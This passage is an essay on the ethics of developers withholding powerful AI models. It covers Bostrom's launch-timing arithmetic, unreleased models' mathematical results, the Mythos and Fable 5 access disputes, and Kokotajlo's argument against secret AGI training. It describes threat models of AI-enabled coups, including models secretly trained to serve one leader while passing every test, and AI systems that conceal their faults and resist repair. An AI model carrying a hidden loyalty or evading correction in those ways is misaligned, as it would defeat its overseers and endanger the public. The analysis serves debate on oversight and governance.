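Fairness is a separate problem. The 25,000 would mostly be people who are already ill, while the delay protects everybody a little, including healthy people who lose nothing by it. Gated access could make this worse if the approved hospitals were all in rich countries. The sick did not agree to wait, and the people a release would endanger did not agree to the risk, so neither delay nor release satisfies everyone's right to consent. The developer could at least ask some of those affected, or let a public body decide.

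Finally, the 5 million victims include only people alive at the time. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent every later generation from existing, and the answer would then depend heavily on whether those future people count morally.

### Bostrom in 2003 and 2026

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Nick Bostrom compared delay with extinction by counting everyone who might ever live. If humanity eventually settles other galaxies, every year of delay in developing the technology loses an enormous number of possible lives. But that future could last billions of years, so a few years' delay would lose only a tiny part of it, while extinction would lose all of it. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

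*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people alive now. It assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could cure ageing. Because about 170,000 people die every day, it compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. In its simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and another 1,400 with it if they survive its launch. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

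That model offers only a choice between launching now and never. Bostrom's next one allows people to wait while safety work lowers the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate today (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which the risk shrinks. The best moment to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, which makes *r* about 0.22. Under the formula, the best choice is then to wait a little over three years and launch with a 10% chance of killing everybody. If the risk started at 5%, the best choice would be to launch at once.

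Few people would accept those odds on behalf of the whole species. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström did not, and in *Full speed ahead* he called such arguments for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic complained that the paper assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. The reply was that counting only existing people may be one part of a more plausible view, and so is worth studying. Bostrom wrote that his analysis did not support any particular policy, and he left the question of future generations to later work.

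The two papers' positions on withholding are closer than a reader might expect from their headline numbers. In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumed that researchers learn about safety fastest once they have the finished system to study. Under that assumption, the best policy was often to build the system quickly and then withhold it for some months or a few years. He was fairly favourable to a leading developer using up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Someone who gives weight to future generations could also accept that pause, but would want it to last much longer if the risk stayed high.

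Bostrom also noted that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch. He worried that the people who control deployment will always be young and healthy enough to prefer another delay.

### Mathematical results from unreleased models

A developer can keep a model private and still publish what it produces. OpenAI did this on 6 October 2026, when it put 722 mathematical manuscripts online, all produced by an unnamed internal model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups, so they don't represent 722 separate discoveries. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some famous problems they address, including the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. OpenAI published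 summaries of the model's reasoning for ten groups, but not the prompts it had used.

Some of the manuscripts have been checked more thoroughly than others. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof so that a computer can verify every step. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean version soon after publication. One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The company said that results without a Lean version might contain mistakes. Even a correct Lean proof doesn't show that a result is new or interesting.

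The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis has much stronger support. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, describes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a four-page note and a very long Lean proof that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The next day the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, certified both the proof and the way it states the hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the check on his own computer and knew of at least three other successful checks. The certification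 covers the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims to have proved a broader version.

No human yet fully understands the proof, which is about 17 million lines long. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that Brian Conrad criticised Alpöge for publishing something he did not fully understand. Conrad is the former doctoral adviser of a mathematician who released a rival, incomplete proof the same day. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to pay the $1 million it offers for a solution.

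For someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true, a published proof is as good as access to the model. Anyone can copy the proof and check it without trusting the company, and it doesn't let anyone ask the model for an exploit. A published proof or drug formula can also reach everyone, whereas the Chamberlens, who shared results but kept their forceps secret, worked one delivery at a time and helped only the families who could get a Chamberlen.

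The people who withhold a model still choose which questions to put to it. OpenAI decided which 4,000 problems to try, and a doctor whose patient has a rare disease can't add one to the list. A company could accept questions from outsiders and run the model for them, which would help a good deal. But this would be slow for work that depends on a long exchange, such as tutoring a student or finding a fault in a hospital's software.

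Mathematicians have objected to this arrangement. An advisory group that OpenAI had consulted, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, asked AI laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that researchers can't use, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). The group also wanted money for people to study the results, and OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences. The request makes sense if mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true and to choose what to work on next. A list of finished proofs gives them less understanding and less choice, and companies with private models can overtake researchers who have been working on a problem for years. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, on the flow of fluids, when OpenAI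 set 10,000 AI agents on it and announced a solution first. Buckmaster said the company had followed the same route. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports accusations that OpenAI used unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, and that OpenAI firmly denies any wrongdoing. Such unequal access can also be a source of power.

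If a developer used a withheld model to design medicines and published every formula, it might preserve a large part of the benefit without giving anyone access. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that this approach can work for mathematics, but their proofs are little evidence that it would help the 25,000 patients in the calculation. The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical use, and a computer can check a proof in a day, while a new drug needs years of trials on people.

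## The case against leaving power with a few keepers

A developer that published every medicine its private model designed would help many patients, but it would still be the only one able to use the model. Some critics of withholding see this exclusive control as the main danger. They worry more about what the keepers of a powerful AI could do to everyone without one than about what a stranger might do with it. Publishing the medicines might even help the keepers win public support, as the Omega Team did in Tegmark's tale with useful products and community jobs.

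### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes how a few people could use AI to seize a country. It starts from the fact that people who seize power need soldiers to carry out the coup, officials to run the country afterwards and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, coup leaders would no longer need their cooperation.

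A leader could replace people with AI workers loyal to him personally. A human officer may refuse an illegal order out of conscience, or for fear of prison if the coup fails. An AI that its developer trained only to obey the leader has neither reason to refuse. Davidson and his colleagues point out that the leader would not have to automate a whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when other forces did not intervene.

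Someone senior at an AI company might also train a model to serve him while behaving normally in every test. Governments and armies would then install it without knowing whom it served. Once AI systems do most of the designing of their successors, each generation could pass this hidden loyalty on to the next, and fewer employees would be in a position to notice.

The keepers might have a much better AI than anyone else, and they could run many copies of it as strategists, hackers, weapons designers and propagandists. Davidson and his colleagues think such a gap could open quickly, because a developer that uses its AI to speed up AI research may be far ahead before rivals or officials understand what it has.

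Withholding a model directly creates only this exclusive access. A model with a hidden loyalty would reach more users if it were released, and a president could replace his officers with a model that anyone can buy. The argument therefore supports public release less than critics of withholding might hope. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that developers share their strongest capabilities with several institutions that can monitor one another, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and train models to refuse to help with a coup no matter who asks.

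Nobody is known to have attempted such a coup, and the models of 2026 can't replace an army or a ministry. The argument also assumes that the AI does what its keepers want. But the keepers could gain an advantage with only some of these abilities. One is hacking, which Mythos Preview was already very good at. Skill at hacking is far from enough to run a country, but it would help someone read an opponent's messages.

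### Competing with the customers

A developer could also gain power lawfully by using its best model to enter other industries. Suppose firms in some industry spend $90 to make a product, and the model would cut that cost to $60. The developer could sell the product for $89, take most of the market and earn $29 on each sale. It could then do the same in another industry, perhaps by lending the model to new companies in return for most of their shares.

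The developer may have little economic reason to compete with existing firms, since it could charge them $29 per product for access to the model and earn about as much without hiring salespeople or building factories. AI companies already make most of their money by selling access.

A developer that withholds a model because it considers it too dangerous to sell can't charge for access, so it can profit from the model only by using it. Even a developer whose fears are sincere therefore has a reason to enter its customers' markets. The temptation grows as models become able to do more of the work that a newcomer to an industry would otherwise hire people to do.

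The AI industry is the clearest example so far. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses Claude in its own AI research but forbids customers to use it to build competing models, a restriction the company calls standard in the industry.

### The ring of Gyges

In Plato's *Republic*, a character named Glaucon tells of a shepherd, usually called Gyges, who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns it on his finger. He uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon then imagines giving such rings to a just man and an unjust man. He claims both would steal and kill, because people behave justly only when they can't get away with injustice.

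Socrates spends much of the dialogue answering Glaucon. He argues that injustice damages the soul of the person who commits it, so even a man with the ring is better off being just. If Socrates is right, a keeper would be wise to behave well, but the king in the story still needed protection in case the shepherd was not wise.

Glaucon probably exaggerates, since some people behave decently when nobody is watching. But outsiders can't tell which keepers would, and a company's executives change. Gyges is protected because nobody can see what he does, so he most resembles a developer that hides its model. The comparison fits Anthropic less well because the public knew it had Mythos Preview, although people had to rely on the company and its partners for most of what they knew about how the model was used.

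### Domination

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit objects to unchecked power even when a good person holds it. In *Republicanism* (1997), he wrote that one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other can make. Interference is arbitrary if the person interfering doesn't have to consider the interests and opinions of those affected.

Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kind master never beats him and lets him do as he likes. Pettit holds that the slave is still unfree, because he lives by his master's permission and has good reason to keep his master in a pleasant mood. On the view that freedom is the absence of interference, the slave is free for as long as this treatment lasts. Conversely, a law may interfere with people a great deal without dominating them, if they have effective control over the government that makes it.

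On Pettit's account, the Peace Authority in Vinge's novel dominated even the people it never harmed, and an AI company with good intentions can do the same. Such people are less free by his definition, but concluding that the keeper wrongs them requires a further argument. That argument is fairly easy to make when the keeper could submit to some outside check and chooses not to. It is harder to blame a keeper who would accept a check that nobody has yet created.

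The argument doesn't cover every withheld model. Nozick's medical researcher doesn't interfere with his patients, and a company that keeps a strong chess program to itself dominates nobody. Domination begins when the capability gives its keepers power over outsiders, for example through a model that can break into their computers. It can also arise when people depend on a service that the company can change or cut off at will.

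One objection is that experts and governments have such power too. A surgeon could kill a patient under anaesthetic, and a state has an army, yet few people want to abolish either. Pettit can answer that both face checks. The surgeon needs the patient's consent, a medical board can take away her licence, and a court can send her to prison. Voters and judges restrain governments, though much better in some countries than in others. AI companies face some checks too. Their customers can move to a rival, their employees can resign or talk to reporters, and a government can step in. But customers can't move if no rival has anything comparable, and none of these checks works on a model that outsiders have never heard of.

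Other philosophers have attacked the idea of domination more directly. In "The Impossibility of Republican Freedom" (2017), Thomas Simpson argued that a large enough group could always overpower any individual, so nobody can be free in Pettit's sense. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is, and on their view a reliably kind keeper takes away very little freedom.

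They are right that a remote chance of abuse matters less than a likely one. But estimating that chance requires knowing what the keepers are like, who will succeed them and how they use the model, and the keepers control most of that information. Outside checks would be worth having on either theory, because they also make abuse less likely.

### Who got access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview and named its launch partners, but not the more than 40 other organisations it admitted. In *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026), Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab declined to say whether the restriction was correct, but was struck by "how reliant we are on the judgment of a handful of private actors". Some open-source developers argued that the world would be safer if every defender had the model.

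Most of the early recipients were American. Large US banks had the model by 21 April, while European banks were still waiting, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026). Retail Banker International reported that Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have access, to keep competition fair and reduce the risk of misuse. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that Razorpay, Pine Labs and the owner of Paytm were among the Indian financial companies that asked for the model to test their own systems. The European Union still had no preview access on 12 May. In *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, Schaefer (2026) warned that this could leave Europe exposed to attacks and more dependent on American technology.

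Two days later, in *Behind the firewall of Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, the Ghanaian columnist Naah (2026) credited Anthropic with being open about the danger. But he objected to so much power collecting inside corporations, and wanted universities, journalists and ordinary citizens to have a say in what happened to it.

Some governments had access to the model when most companies did not. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), one of several recipients Anthropic had not named, was using it. Earlier that year the Pentagon, of which the NSA is part, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. British security agencies had access through AISI.

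The White House also blocked a plan to admit about 70 more companies, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Security was one concern. Officials also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the new companies without hindering the government's own use, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", in a statement printed in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). If the reports are accurate, the government was both the body best placed to check Anthropic on the public's behalf and a customer protecting its own access.

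On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. It estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such partners is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible with few users. A small clinic benefits if its software supplier repairs a flaw, but it gets no help with a program written only for the clinic. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, about one in a thousand had access.

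Ten days later, the Commerce Department's order barred all foreign nationals from the company's newest models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) reports that some people abroad saw it as proof that Washington had a "kill switch" for American AI. The order fits Pettit's definition better than the original refusal did. A European company that had started to rely on Fable 5 lost it overnight because of a decision by officials it could not vote out, and its position was the same whether or not they meant well.

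### The Stimson Center's critique

In *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, criticises both Anthropic and the US government. It argues that gated releases and export controls give a few companies and agencies more power but do little to fix the weak systems that make attacks so damaging. It notes that the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the main US civilian cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. It also suspects that officials could use AI controls to punish companies that defy them, since the June order followed Anthropic's public quarrel with the Pentagon.

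The institute would put the effort into repairing software faster, building stronger defences and supporting open models, so that outsiders depend less on anybody's permission. But a government can pay for repairs and restrict a model at the same time, and Project Glasswing was meant to get flaws repaired. Better defences also take years to build, so they could not have replaced the restriction in April. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview. Its stronger argument is that the restriction sets a precedent, which a less scrupulous company could use to justify controlling who uses its AI and which questions it will answer.

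### Fable 5's hidden downgrades

Within a day of releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public, Anthropic had to defend a restriction of this kind. It had told users that questions about hacking, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, might go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users would be told when this happened. But the 319-page system card described another restriction, on requests for help developing advanced language models, such as designing specialised chips or the systems that train a model on many machines. Users would not see when this restriction applied, according to the original text quoted by Willison (2026). Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the user's prompt or the model's internal workings.

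Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned the use of Claude to develop rival models, but it thought it needed a technical barrier against the developers most likely to break that rule.

AI researchers were furious. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay posted the day after the release, complained that the launch announcement had left out the restriction. It also gave Anthropic's side, suggesting that a hidden safeguard is harder to defeat because attackers can't tell which attempts have got past it. But honest users can't tell when the safeguard has affected their answers either, so a safety researcher whose work resembles model development might get a poor answer and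 blame her own idea, and she could not report the mistake. The essay also accused Anthropic of making it harder for rivals and academics to catch up.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule, under which the company with the best model would agree not to use it to develop more advanced AI, while everyone else could. This would stop the leader from using the model to extend its lead, but it would help less careful developers catch up, which Anthropic feared.

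On 10 June Anthropic announced that it would make the restriction visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to withstand people who probe it, which takes time to get right. It had chosen a hidden safeguard because it could release one sooner and target it more narrowly. By 11 June Anthropic had revised the system card and listed the changes.

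The restriction was small, and Anthropic had disclosed it in a public document. Critics found it almost at once and got it changed within two days. Outsiders had this much power over the company because it had published the restriction. A company that wanted to avoid the argument could have left the passage out, and users would then have found it very hard to prove that anything was wrong.

The apology also covered only the secrecy. Anthropic continued to downgrade these requests, and told Quiroz-Gutierrez it did so partly to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. A user can now see that Anthropic has turned her down and take the work elsewhere, but she still has no more say in which requests the company restricts.

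### Whether the public would have the best model again

Soon after the Mythos announcement in April 2026, one commentator wrote that since the launch of ChatGPT, anyone with a few dollars had been able to use the best model of the time. He predicted that the public would probably never have that access again, except perhaps for short periods when a company with a different policy took the lead.

Access to the best models was not quite equal in the past either. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT, but did not release GPT-4 to the public until March 2023. Until then, the company's staff had a much better model than its customers did.

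The first test of the prediction came on 9 June, when Fable 5 became available to the public. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic called the most capable model it had ever trained, and the two scored about equally well on tasks that did not trigger Fable 5's extra safeguards. So two months after the prediction, anyone could pay to use what was probably the best announced model for most kinds of work, though for hacking and sensitive biology they got roughly the abilities of Opus 4.8. The government's order then cut off even this access for over two weeks. In September the public also got OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, but by the end of that month both OpenAI and Google were holding back newer models.

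For ordinary work, the prediction proved wrong within two months, and companies still have a strong commercial reason to sell their best models. It has held up better for the most dangerous abilities, which Anthropic still reserves for approved users. Eight months is too short to test a prediction of "never", and even the June result applies only to announced models.

### Few developers or many users

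Powerful AI is easier to regulate when only a few companies control it. A government can inspect four or five companies, require them to keep records and punish them if they lie, but it can't do that with millions of people who have downloaded a model. An international agreement would also be easier to enforce if only a few companies could build the systems it covered.

When only a few companies hold powerful AI, someone who wants to misuse it has fewer companies to deal with. A president who wanted an AI loyal to himself would find it easier to pressure four chief executives than a whole industry. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic shows why more than one party should have a say. Anthropic refused to allow uses it considered wrong, and the government then went to considerable lengths to punish it. If the government had owned the only such model, nobody could have refused. The government's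 role mattered too, since without it nobody could have overruled the company.

Wide release also gives power to people who will abuse it. A hospital gains little freedom from an open model if thousands of criminals can use it to break into the hospital's computers and interfere with its work at will. They would dominate the hospital too, though each would have far less power than Anthropic.

Sharing a model with more approved organisations has the same drawback on a smaller scale. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each one has an independent 0.5% chance per year of misusing its access or letting an outsider get hold of it. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. With 200 it is about 63%, and with 100,000 it is practically certain. One failure might do little harm, but widening access to make the arrangement fairer still increases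 the risk.

Some of the benefits of dispersed power don't require everyone to have the model. Two or three competing developers, a court that can hear complaints from excluded organisations, and a public body that approves the criteria for access would all limit the keepers' power without giving criminals an exploit. Critics who fear concentrated power have a better case for these measures than for putting the most dangerous models online.

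### Whether company promises bind

Without such outside checks, the public has to rely on companies' promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. This was one of the firmest promises any AI company had made, but Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

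Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument has some merit, since in the earlier example of five developers, perfect caution by one of them barely reduced the danger.

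But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and people valued the promise because it seemed to apply even when stopping would be expensive. A promise to pause only with a comfortable lead does not apply when the race is close, which is when a company is most tempted to take risks. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. Anthropic had always been free to amend the policy, and no outsider had a contract that could prevent a change.

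The company's later conduct is mixed evidence. Six weeks after dropping the promise, it restricted Mythos Preview, although its policy did not require it to. But on 2 June Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of, itself included, had safeguards robust enough for general release, and a week later it released Fable 5. The safeguards may already have been nearly ready, and Anthropic reported that testers found them extremely difficult to break. But an outsider could not tell from the two announcements whether the company had met its standard that week or lowered it.

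So a written policy is a poor guide to what a company will do, in either direction. A promise is more reliable if breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it, for instance because a regulator could fine the company or a customer could sue. A company's reputation can also suffer, as it did in the protests over Fable 5, but only if people find out what the company did. Anthropic published both versions of its policy, which is how the public knows that it abandoned its promise to pause. If it had left the promise in place and quietly ignored it while training a model nobody had heard of, there might have been no protest.

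## The case for withholding the model but not the facts

Critics got Anthropic to change the hidden restriction on Fable 5 because the company had described it in print. A company that withholds a whole model could be just as open, telling the public what the model can do, what the company uses it for and why nobody else can have it.

*Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, argued for something like this a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It accepts that Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly by holding the model back, but complains that the public saw mostly the model's successes. Contractors who checked 198 of the model's reports agreed with its severity ratings 89% of the time, but Anthropic did not say how many false alarms the model raised before anyone filtered its output. That number matters to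 the case for withholding, because an amateur attacker gets much less out of a model if he needs an expert to sort its findings. The essay calls for mandatory disclosure of such figures, independent audits and funded access for academic researchers.

### Kant's publicity test

Immanuel Kant set out a test for secret policies, known as the publicity principle, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the person doing it could not publicly declare the principle behind it. He thought that if a person has to hide his principle because everyone would resist it, they must resist because it threatens them all with injustice.

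A company might have a model that does most of its AI research but sell the public an older one. It tells nobody outside about the new model and hopes to be far ahead before anyone finds out. Its executives expect that voters would demand a halt if they knew. Announcing "we are hiding this model so that nobody can stop us" would defeat the purpose, so the executives fail Kant's publicity test. They would pass if they announced the model and kept its weights secure, because the security would work just as well if people knew about it.

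Applied mechanically, the test rules out some just policies. A family that hides refugees from a murderous government can't announce its policy, yet it does nothing unjust. The executives might claim to be in a similar position, because a frightened public would stop research that would benefit everyone. But Kant was writing about a principle that everyone would have reason to resist, and only the persecutors have reason to resist the family. The company's research could endanger anybody, so the public has a much stronger claim to know about it than the persecutors have to know where the refugees are.

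Kant also saw that a policy can pass the test and still be unjust, because someone with overwhelming power doesn't need to hide his intentions. If the model made the company strong enough to ignore voters, the company could publish its plans in full, but this would not make its domination of everyone else more acceptable.

### Secrets for the greater good

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, denied that an act is right only if a person could defend it in public. Utilitarians judge an act by its effect on everyone's happiness. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick considered acts that would do good if nobody knew of them but harm if other people followed the example, and concluded that secrecy could make them right. He added that utilitarians should keep this conclusion fairly secret too.

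Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended him in "Secrecy in Consequentialism" (2010). They agree that openness usually has better results, but think anyone who judges acts by their results has to allow exceptions. For example, a doctor who once breaks a sound rule to save a patient may do only good if the exception stays secret, but advertising it would weaken the rule for every other patient.

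The executives could use this argument if they honestly believed that hiding the model would be best for everybody. They would have to estimate how likely the model is to be safe, how badly the public would react to an announcement, and how much trust they would lose if the secret came out. They stand to make a fortune if they conclude that secrecy is best, and they are hiding the model from the people most likely to spot an error in their estimates. So a utilitarian has good reason to distrust the executives' conclusion even if Sidgwick was right in principle.

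The philosopher Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of British colonial governors. He pictured an elite who know the real reasons for a society's rules while everyone else just follows them. He objected to this even if the elite's calculations are correct, because it leaves people no room to understand and question the arrangements they live under.

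De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that a secret exception doesn't require a ruling class, since anyone might come across a case for one. This is a fair defence of the doctor but a much weaker one of the company, whose executives would be a small, lasting group deciding for people who didn't know there was anything to decide.

### When the reason for a secret is public

In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok treats secrecy more sympathetically than lying. She defines it as intentional concealment and thinks it needs no excuse in general, because people could hardly protect their plans or their private lives without it. But when the people keeping a secret have power over others, she thinks those others can demand a justification. Bok also warns that secrecy damages the judgement of people who keep secrets, because they hear less criticism and can go on making the same mistake. The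 company's staff face this problem when they try to find out whether a model that helps design its own successors is safe, because they have cut themselves off from most of the people who could tell them they are wrong.

The American political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson offer a more usable rule in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). A government may keep a policy secret only if the case for its secrecy is public, so that citizens can challenge it. Unmarked police cars are an easy example. Everyone can know that the police use them, and argue about whether they should, without knowing which cars they are.

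Under this rule, the company could withhold the model's weights, its design and any software flaws the model had found, as long as it explained why. It could not hide the model's existence, because people cannot debate whether a model should be secret if they don't know it exists. The executives might object that announcing the model would be dangerous, since rivals would learn that a machine can do AI research. Araman faces the same problem in "The Dead Past", because he cannot explain the ban without revealing the secret it protects.

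A legislature could avoid part of this problem by debating a general rule in advance. The rule might let a developer keep a new model's existence secret from the public for three months if it told a regulator at once. Citizens could then accept or reject the rule before any particular model existed. But Gutmann and Thompson had in mind officials whom voters can remove. Company executives don't face that check, so there is a case for holding them to a stricter rule.

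### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led the work on *AI 2027*, made his own argument in the AI Futures Project's 2025 *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every kind of mental work, and he thinks there is a good chance that somebody will train one before 2030.

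Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically have a new capability for three to nine months before they announce it. He expected them to wait longer once their models could automate research, because their leaders would fear a public backhash, competitors racing harder, and perhaps an order to stop. He compared them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid their work on the first atomic bombs from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

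As a result, a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks a company would tell the President about the project even if its motives were bad, because a President who first heard about it from a whistleblower might shut it down, whereas one who already shared the secret would regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

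Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was an AI with the wrong goals that its developers believed was safe. Developers can repair many faults once they notice them. But some faults would lead an AI to hide the problem and resist repair, and if the AI was more capable than its developers and had wide access to their systems, one such fault might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If the AI turned out to be safe, the few people who controlled it would have unprecedented power over everyone else. He doesn't assume they are villains, but they might worry about standing trial for reckless decisions they had made along the way, and ask the AI how to avoid it.

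Kokotajlo used to think openness was the greater danger, because it would start a race that the least careful developer would win. He changed his mind partly because he now thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government would find out about an American project whether or not the American public did. He had also hoped good people would get to AGI first, but he came to doubt that even they would resist the temptation to abuse it. And he had thought of openness too simply, as a choice between publishing the weights and saying nothing. He now wants the public to know what the newest systems can do and scientists to be able to study them, without terrorists getting the weights.

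His proposals start with a promise. Chief executives would say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and that they won't do it. Companies or governments would then set reporting rules that made the promise hard to break:

- Once a company's models reached a certain score on agreed tests, it would keep a public list of its best internal results.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company still used internally.
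- The company would publish a "safety case", a document arguing that its systems do not endanger the public, and keep it up to date.
- Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

Kokotajlo says he is not confident in his argument, and is less confident in any particular set of recommendations.

### Whether disclosure helps rivals

Disclosure could speed up everyone who is behind in AI development. Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate this risk. The Chinese government would probably already know most of what was disclosed through spying. He points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. A safety case also does little to help anyone build a faster model.

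In that example, a government hid a project from its own legislature but failed to hide it from an enemy, though one case can't show how often this happens. It also isn't evidence about competitors at home. In the LessWrong discussion of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, one commenter doubted that American companies spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. He feared that published scores and outside access would show other developers which research to pursue and help them raise money for it. Competitors could also train their own models on the answers the company's model gives, a technique known as distillation.

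Another commenter replied that a rule binding every company would have different effects from one company's voluntary disclosure. Investors and people in the industry may already know roughly what is happening, while everyone else can dismiss the rumours as hype. This seems right for a list of test scores. A company that sees a rival's score learns that something is possible, which may well push it to work harder, but not how to do it.

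Giving 10,000 people access is riskier. If each had a 0.5% chance per year of misusing the model (the invented figure used earlier for approved organisations), there would be about 50 cases a year. The commenters discussed limiting how much each researcher could use the model and having people audit about one transcript in a thousand. These limits would make distillation harder, but they would also hinder the safety research that justifies the access. Kokotajlo's proposals can be adopted separately, so a government worried about distillation could start with the published scores and safety cases.

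A more pessimistic commenter thought that telling people would not change who ended up with the power. He argued that it would belong to whoever chose the AI's goals, either the developers or, if they told him, the President, and that no existing procedure could let humanity as a whole choose. Kokotajlo partly concedes this, since he expects the same small group to make the decisions even if companies adopt his proposals. He hopes the group would at least hear from a wider range of people first, and that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into checking its reasoning. He also thinks an attempt to seize power is less likely when the rest of society knows what is happening.

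### What AI researchers expect

Others share Kokotajlo's expectation that companies will keep such models to themselves. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

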